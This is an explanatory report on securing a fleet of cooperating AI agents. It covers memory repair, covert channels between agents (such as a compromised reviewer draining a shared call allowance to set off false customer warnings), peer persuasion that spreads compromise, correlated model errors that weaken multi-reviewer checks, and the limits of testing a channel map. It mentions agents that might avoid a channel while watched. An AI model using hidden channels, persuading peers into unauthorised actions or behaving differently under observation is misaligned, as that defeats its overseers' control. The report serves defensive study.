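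On 150 test cases using GPT-4o, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% after erasing the whole memory. But when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory, the failure returned in 26.6% of the cases that had seemed fixed. Rerunning nearly every step reduced this to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. The researchers also gave the method a correct list of the faulty memories, which a company would first have to find. The test is weak evidence about cleaning up long chains of copies, because 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined had other support and stayed in use.

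*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining suspect material and recording its origins before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy evidence needed for the investigation. The company should therefore block access to the note in M first, then trace its copies, and delete the note last.

Operators have little evidence on how well such repairs work in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found 27 relevant works, none of which reported how often recovery succeeded, how much state it lost or what it cost. Wang and colleagues later measured success and cost, but on artificial faults.

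Restoring the whole system to an earlier state has a different drawback, because it doesn't undo actions already taken outside the system. LangGraph can return a workflow to a saved checkpoint and run it again. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this removed the false content in all 18 runs that had it, but it also reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. In the company's network, customers might receive the same email twice, and if the first one gave the wrong version number, staff would still have to send a correction.

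## Channels and shared causes that the graph leaves out

Reachable sets, cuts and Airlock's traces cover only the channels that someone has listed. In the earlier example, one forgotten edge, D→M, gave the reviewer V a path to outbound mail Y, and a proof about the incomplete graph would not have revealed the gap.

Suppose the six agents share an account with a model provider that limits how many calls they can make each hour. The analyst A normally uses several calls to work out which customers a flaw affects. If the provider refuses those calls, A sends a standard warning to every customer. A compromised V can use up the allowance by reviewing the same repair repeatedly, and customers then receive emails about a flaw that doesn't affect them. V can do this without sending A a message or writing anything that A reads. An account with a usage limit therefore needs edges back to the agents,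 unlike the shared service account K earlier.

### Anything one agent can change and another can observe

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes how an ordinary program can leak confidential data. A customer wants to run someone else's program on the data without letting it reach the program's owner. The program could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file or send it in a message. It could also encode the data in the bill, in the locking and unlocking of a file, or in how heavily it loads the computer. Lampson called the bill a *legitimate channel*, meaning one that has a proper purpose but can carry extra information, and system load a *covert channel*, meaning one that nobody designed to carry information at all.

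One of Lampson's rules resembles a reachability search. If a program must not leak, every program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts that program not to help it leak. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into them and that the operating system enforce the decision. The company could similarly give each agent a fixed allowance of calls. V could then no longer use up A's share, but the company would pay for unused capacity whenever an agent had little to do.

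Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An engineer writing on Multicians, a site about the Multics operating system, concludes that any dynamically shared resource is a channel. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's question from fixed programs to AI agents that learn and act strategically. Such agents might find channels that no designer considered. Zhan and colleagues recount the OpenAI–Hugging Face case of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared service.

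### Listing shared resources

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a systematic way to look for hidden channels. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents or its lock, and a column for each operation that programs can perform. Each cell records whether the operation can read the attribute, modify it or both. An attribute can be a channel only if its row shows that it can be both read and modified. The analyst then dismisses rows where the two parties are already allowed to communicate openly, where the observer learns nothing useful, or where the same program modifies and reads the attribute.

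A simplified version for the company lists agents instead of operations:

| Shared attribute | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the notes in M | W, A | A, C | already in the graph |
| Calls left in the allowance | all six agents | all six agents | new edges, including V→A |
| Lock on the file that holds a repair | C, V | C, V | new edge V→C |
| A's unsent drafts | A | A | no edge to another agent |
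| List of approved packages | staff | C, D | no edge from an agent, unless staff rely on agents' output |

The second row connects every agent to every other, so a search of the new graph finds that each agent can reach all the others and both sinks. This is true but unhelpful, because V can use the allowance to delay A or trigger a standard email, but not to tell A that version 4.2 is safe. The company could label edges by what they can carry and run one search for false text and another for delays. Giving each agent a separate allowance would remove these shared-allowance edges.

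Kemmerer also requires the sender and receiver of a covert channel to have some way to coordinate, because the receiver has to interpret what it observes. An influence edge doesn't require coordination, since A reacts to a refused call even if it has no information that V caused the refusal.

The analyst finds indirect channels by following entries through the table. In Kemmerer's example, logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, so anyone who can read the list might learn something about the passwords. The analyst adds such indirect entries until no new ones appear, using the same kind of reasoning as following paths in a graph.

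Some channels appear only in the finished code. A design might include a list of the programs that have a file open without giving the list a maximum length. The code has to set one, and a program can then signal to others by filling the list. Kemmerer therefore recommends repeating the analysis as the design develops. The method found channels in a real network component, with a typical capacity of 20 bits per second and a maximum of 5,000, and the designers changed the component to block or slow them. Kemmerer says the method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but can't guarantee it.

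### People who pass on agents' output

The bill in Lampson's example reaches a person, and people can complete a path that the software does not provide. Suppose the release manager H reads a report from the web reader W and pastes part of it into an urgent instruction to the deployer D. This adds the path W→H→D→X, which avoids V. D may also give the text more weight because it comes from a manager.

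Output can also return to the network from outside. If A emails a false warning to customers, one of them might repeat it on a public forum that W reads the next day. The sink Y then has a path back to W. The company can't put a gate on a customer's conversation, but it can check text when it re-enters the network. For example, the tool that H uses to instruct D could keep the original source label on anything H pastes from an agent's report.

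H might catch the error, but as with V, that chance alone doesn't remove the edge.

### Persuasion as a second layer

Agents can also persuade one another, and Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second layer of edges. In the technical layer, a compromise spreads through shared credentials or tools. In the persuasion layer, a compromised agent makes a harmful request look authorised, and the recipient carries it out using its own permissions.

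The two layers can sustain an outbreak together even if each would die out alone. Take a large fleet with these invented numbers:

- Each agent has technical links to an average of c = 4 others, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q = 0.2. One compromised agent therefore compromises cq = 0.8 others.
- Each agent can send messages to an average of c′ = 10 others, and persuades each recipient with probability p = 0.04. One compromised agent therefore persuades c′p = 0.4 others.

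Both products are below 1, but their sum is 1.2. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula for randomly connected fleets, a large outbreak then reaches a share S of the fleet that satisfies S = 1 − e^(−1.2S). The positive solution is 31%.

The sum is the right threshold only if a persuaded agent then spreads the fault in both ways. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a persuaded agent might have nothing technical to pass on. The matrix of new cases then has a zero in one corner, and its spectral radius is the larger of cq and c′p instead of their sum. With the same numbers, the spectral radius is 0.8, so the fault dies out. The earlier test for two classes of agents also covers the cases in between.

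| What a persuaded agent spreads | New technical compromises it causes | New agents it persuades | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault in both ways, at full rates | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Half as many technical compromises | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Persuasion only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

The growth factor exceeds 1 when a persuaded agent causes more than 0.3 technical compromises. Even in the last row, persuasion raises the average number of agents affected by one technical compromise from 5 to 8.3, counting the agent first compromised.

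Nagaraj and Lee consider the first row realistic when agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often to write something that others will read. Neither they nor anyone they cite has measured p in a real fleet. The nearest evidence they give is a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which reversing the colours that marked good and bad news turned about a quarter of the agents' decisions into outright errors, even though the text still gave the probabilities. The experiment shows that agents respond to presentation, but it didn't include a compromised peer making requests.

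The two layers need different controls. Protecting credentials and isolating tools lowers c and q. The company could lower p by marking which text comes from a peer and ensuring that a peer's request never carries the operator's authority. Restricting which agents can message which others lowers c′.

### Failures that need no path

Many agents can also fail at once without influencing one another. Suppose the company updates the model behind all six agents, and the new version treats release 4.10 of a library as older than 4.9. The coder C picks the wrong release, V approves it and A tells customers that it is safe. All three errors come from the shared model, so a cut between the agents doesn't remove them. A flawed shared prompt or a poisoned document that several agents read directly can have the same effect.

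Adding more agents doesn't reduce the harm per agent from a shared failure. In an invented example from Nagaraj and Lee, each agent causes an average of 0.15 units of harm per period, and in 3% of periods a shared failure adds 1 unit per agent. The shared failure occurs in three fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so a large fleet averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75 units per agent in those periods. Without the shared failure, separate accidents would even out as the fleet grew, and that average would approach 0.15.

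Even if every agent uses a different model, a fleet's average harm might still rise under stress because agents copy one another more. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet with no shared model, prompt or tool. Each agent's harm averages 0.15 without copying, and copying adds a fraction of its peers' average harm, 10% in normal periods and 60% under stress. The fleet's average harm is then 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17 in normal periods and 0.15/0.4 ≈ 0.38 under stress, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise under stress a conjecture, since no experiment has tested it.

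### How often different models make the same mistake

Current models from different companies share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 means they always fail together. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

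This matters for the company's plan to have two reviewers, V and V₂, sign each repair. If each misses a bad repair with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability

e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, that is 6.0%, six times the 1% expected from independent reviewers. Reviewing code is a different task from comparing answers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

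Hossain and colleagues also convert the average correlation into an effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Their three frontier judges provide about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models on rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. These figures describe how much averaging reduces random variation and don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

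Buying models from different providers doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the same 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives several likely reasons: providers train on overlapping public data, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07. But a mixed group of 11 judges reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges, so the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

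The evidence from programming is closer to C's job. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by twelve models for 224 problems often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting gained less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and no combination beat the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

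Pairwise correlations can miss the most dangerous case, in which every model fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as two independent models would be. If all three are independent, they are all wrong 12.5% of the time. But they are all wrong 25% of the time if there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first model is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three.

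*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and reports a real example. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also look like a failure of every model, and Chen had to correct an earlier grading program that misjudged long answers.

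Choosing dissimilar models may make them somewhat less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 703 pairs of models. It measured similarity by how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together, after adjusting for the characters the answers used. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). This is a correlation across existing models, so it doesn't show that a company would get the same benefit by selecting for dissimilarity.

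Some linked errors come from the setup rather than the models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, Ali found no groups when answers were drawn independently, but did find them when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, little structure remained after accounting for overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because models can fail on the same question even if the questions don't form groups. But it suggests that giving V and V₂ the same prompt could link errors that would otherwise be independent.

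### Adding the common cause to the graph

The company can represent a shared model as an extra source node S, with an edge to each of the six agents. Of the four smallest node cuts that protect the sinks from W, only {A, D} also protects them from S. The others fail because S reaches A or D directly. Gates on A→Y and D→X also work if they are ordinary programs. If a gate uses the same model to check whether an action looks safe, S also has an edge to the gate, which may fail along with the agents.

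The extra node also makes the probabilities more realistic, because the company can calculate them separately with and without the common cause. Suppose 6% of bad repairs get past every reviewer that uses the model, and each reviewer independently misses 4.3% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses about 10% overall, and two reviewers both miss 6.2%. Adding a third reviewer lowers that only to 6.0%. The shared coin used earlier is the extreme case, in which the common cause alone determines what the reviewers miss.

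This repair covers only causes that someone has thought of. If V₂ moves to a different model, S splits into two nodes, but overlapping training data may still connect them through a third node that nobody can inspect. Modeling a single common cause can also be too simple, as Chen's mathematics problems show. The company can't cut an agent off from its own model while the agent keeps working, but it can update the agents one at a time, so that a bad version shows up in C's repairs while V still runs the old one.

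The company can't tell from failure totals alone whether the failures have a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee explain that agents will fail together if they share a weakness, if one infects another, or if they respond to one another's behaviour. To tell these apart, the company has to deliberately change something, such as which agents can exchange messages, and see whether the pattern persists.

### Testing the map

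The simplest test is to compare the graph with observed traffic. If a record shows that something passed from V to A and the graph has no such path, the graph is incomplete. The record should come from a source other than the software that enforces the graph. For example, Airlock's journals contain only events that pass through its control programs, so the company could compare them with logs from its network equipment and from each outside service.

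The company can also introduce changes and look for their effects. It might put a harmless, distinctive phrase in V's output and search for it in M, A's drafts and outgoing email. That would reveal copying but miss a paraphrase or a delay. To find delays, the company could change V's workload at randomly chosen times and check whether A's emails change too. Random timing matters because a busy day could affect both agents without either influencing the other. If A's emails change with V's workload, some channel exists, even if nobody yet knows that it is the allowance of calls.

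Unexplained harm is a weaker clue that the graph leaves something out. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a system whose risk depended on several known factors, then added a hidden one. The known factors went from explaining 95% of the variation to explaining 53%. In a real system, poor measurements could cause the same drop, so a drop would be a reason to investigate but not evidence of a particular channel.

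Clean tests can't prove that a map is complete, though a single unexpected transfer can show that it isn't. If a hidden channel shows up in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent runs will all miss it (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 clean runs suggest only that any channel the tests could detect appears in fewer than about 1% of similar runs. They give no limit for channels the tests can't detect, such as one that works through delays if the company searched only for copied text.

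Future runs may also differ from the tests. V's use of the allowance might affect A only when many flaws appear on the same day, and an attacker who knew this could wait for such a day. An agent might also avoid using a channel while it is being observed. Reid and colleagues describe this limit for agents' abilities, where an evaluation can show that a capability exists but can't establish its absence if the party being evaluated has a reason to hide it.
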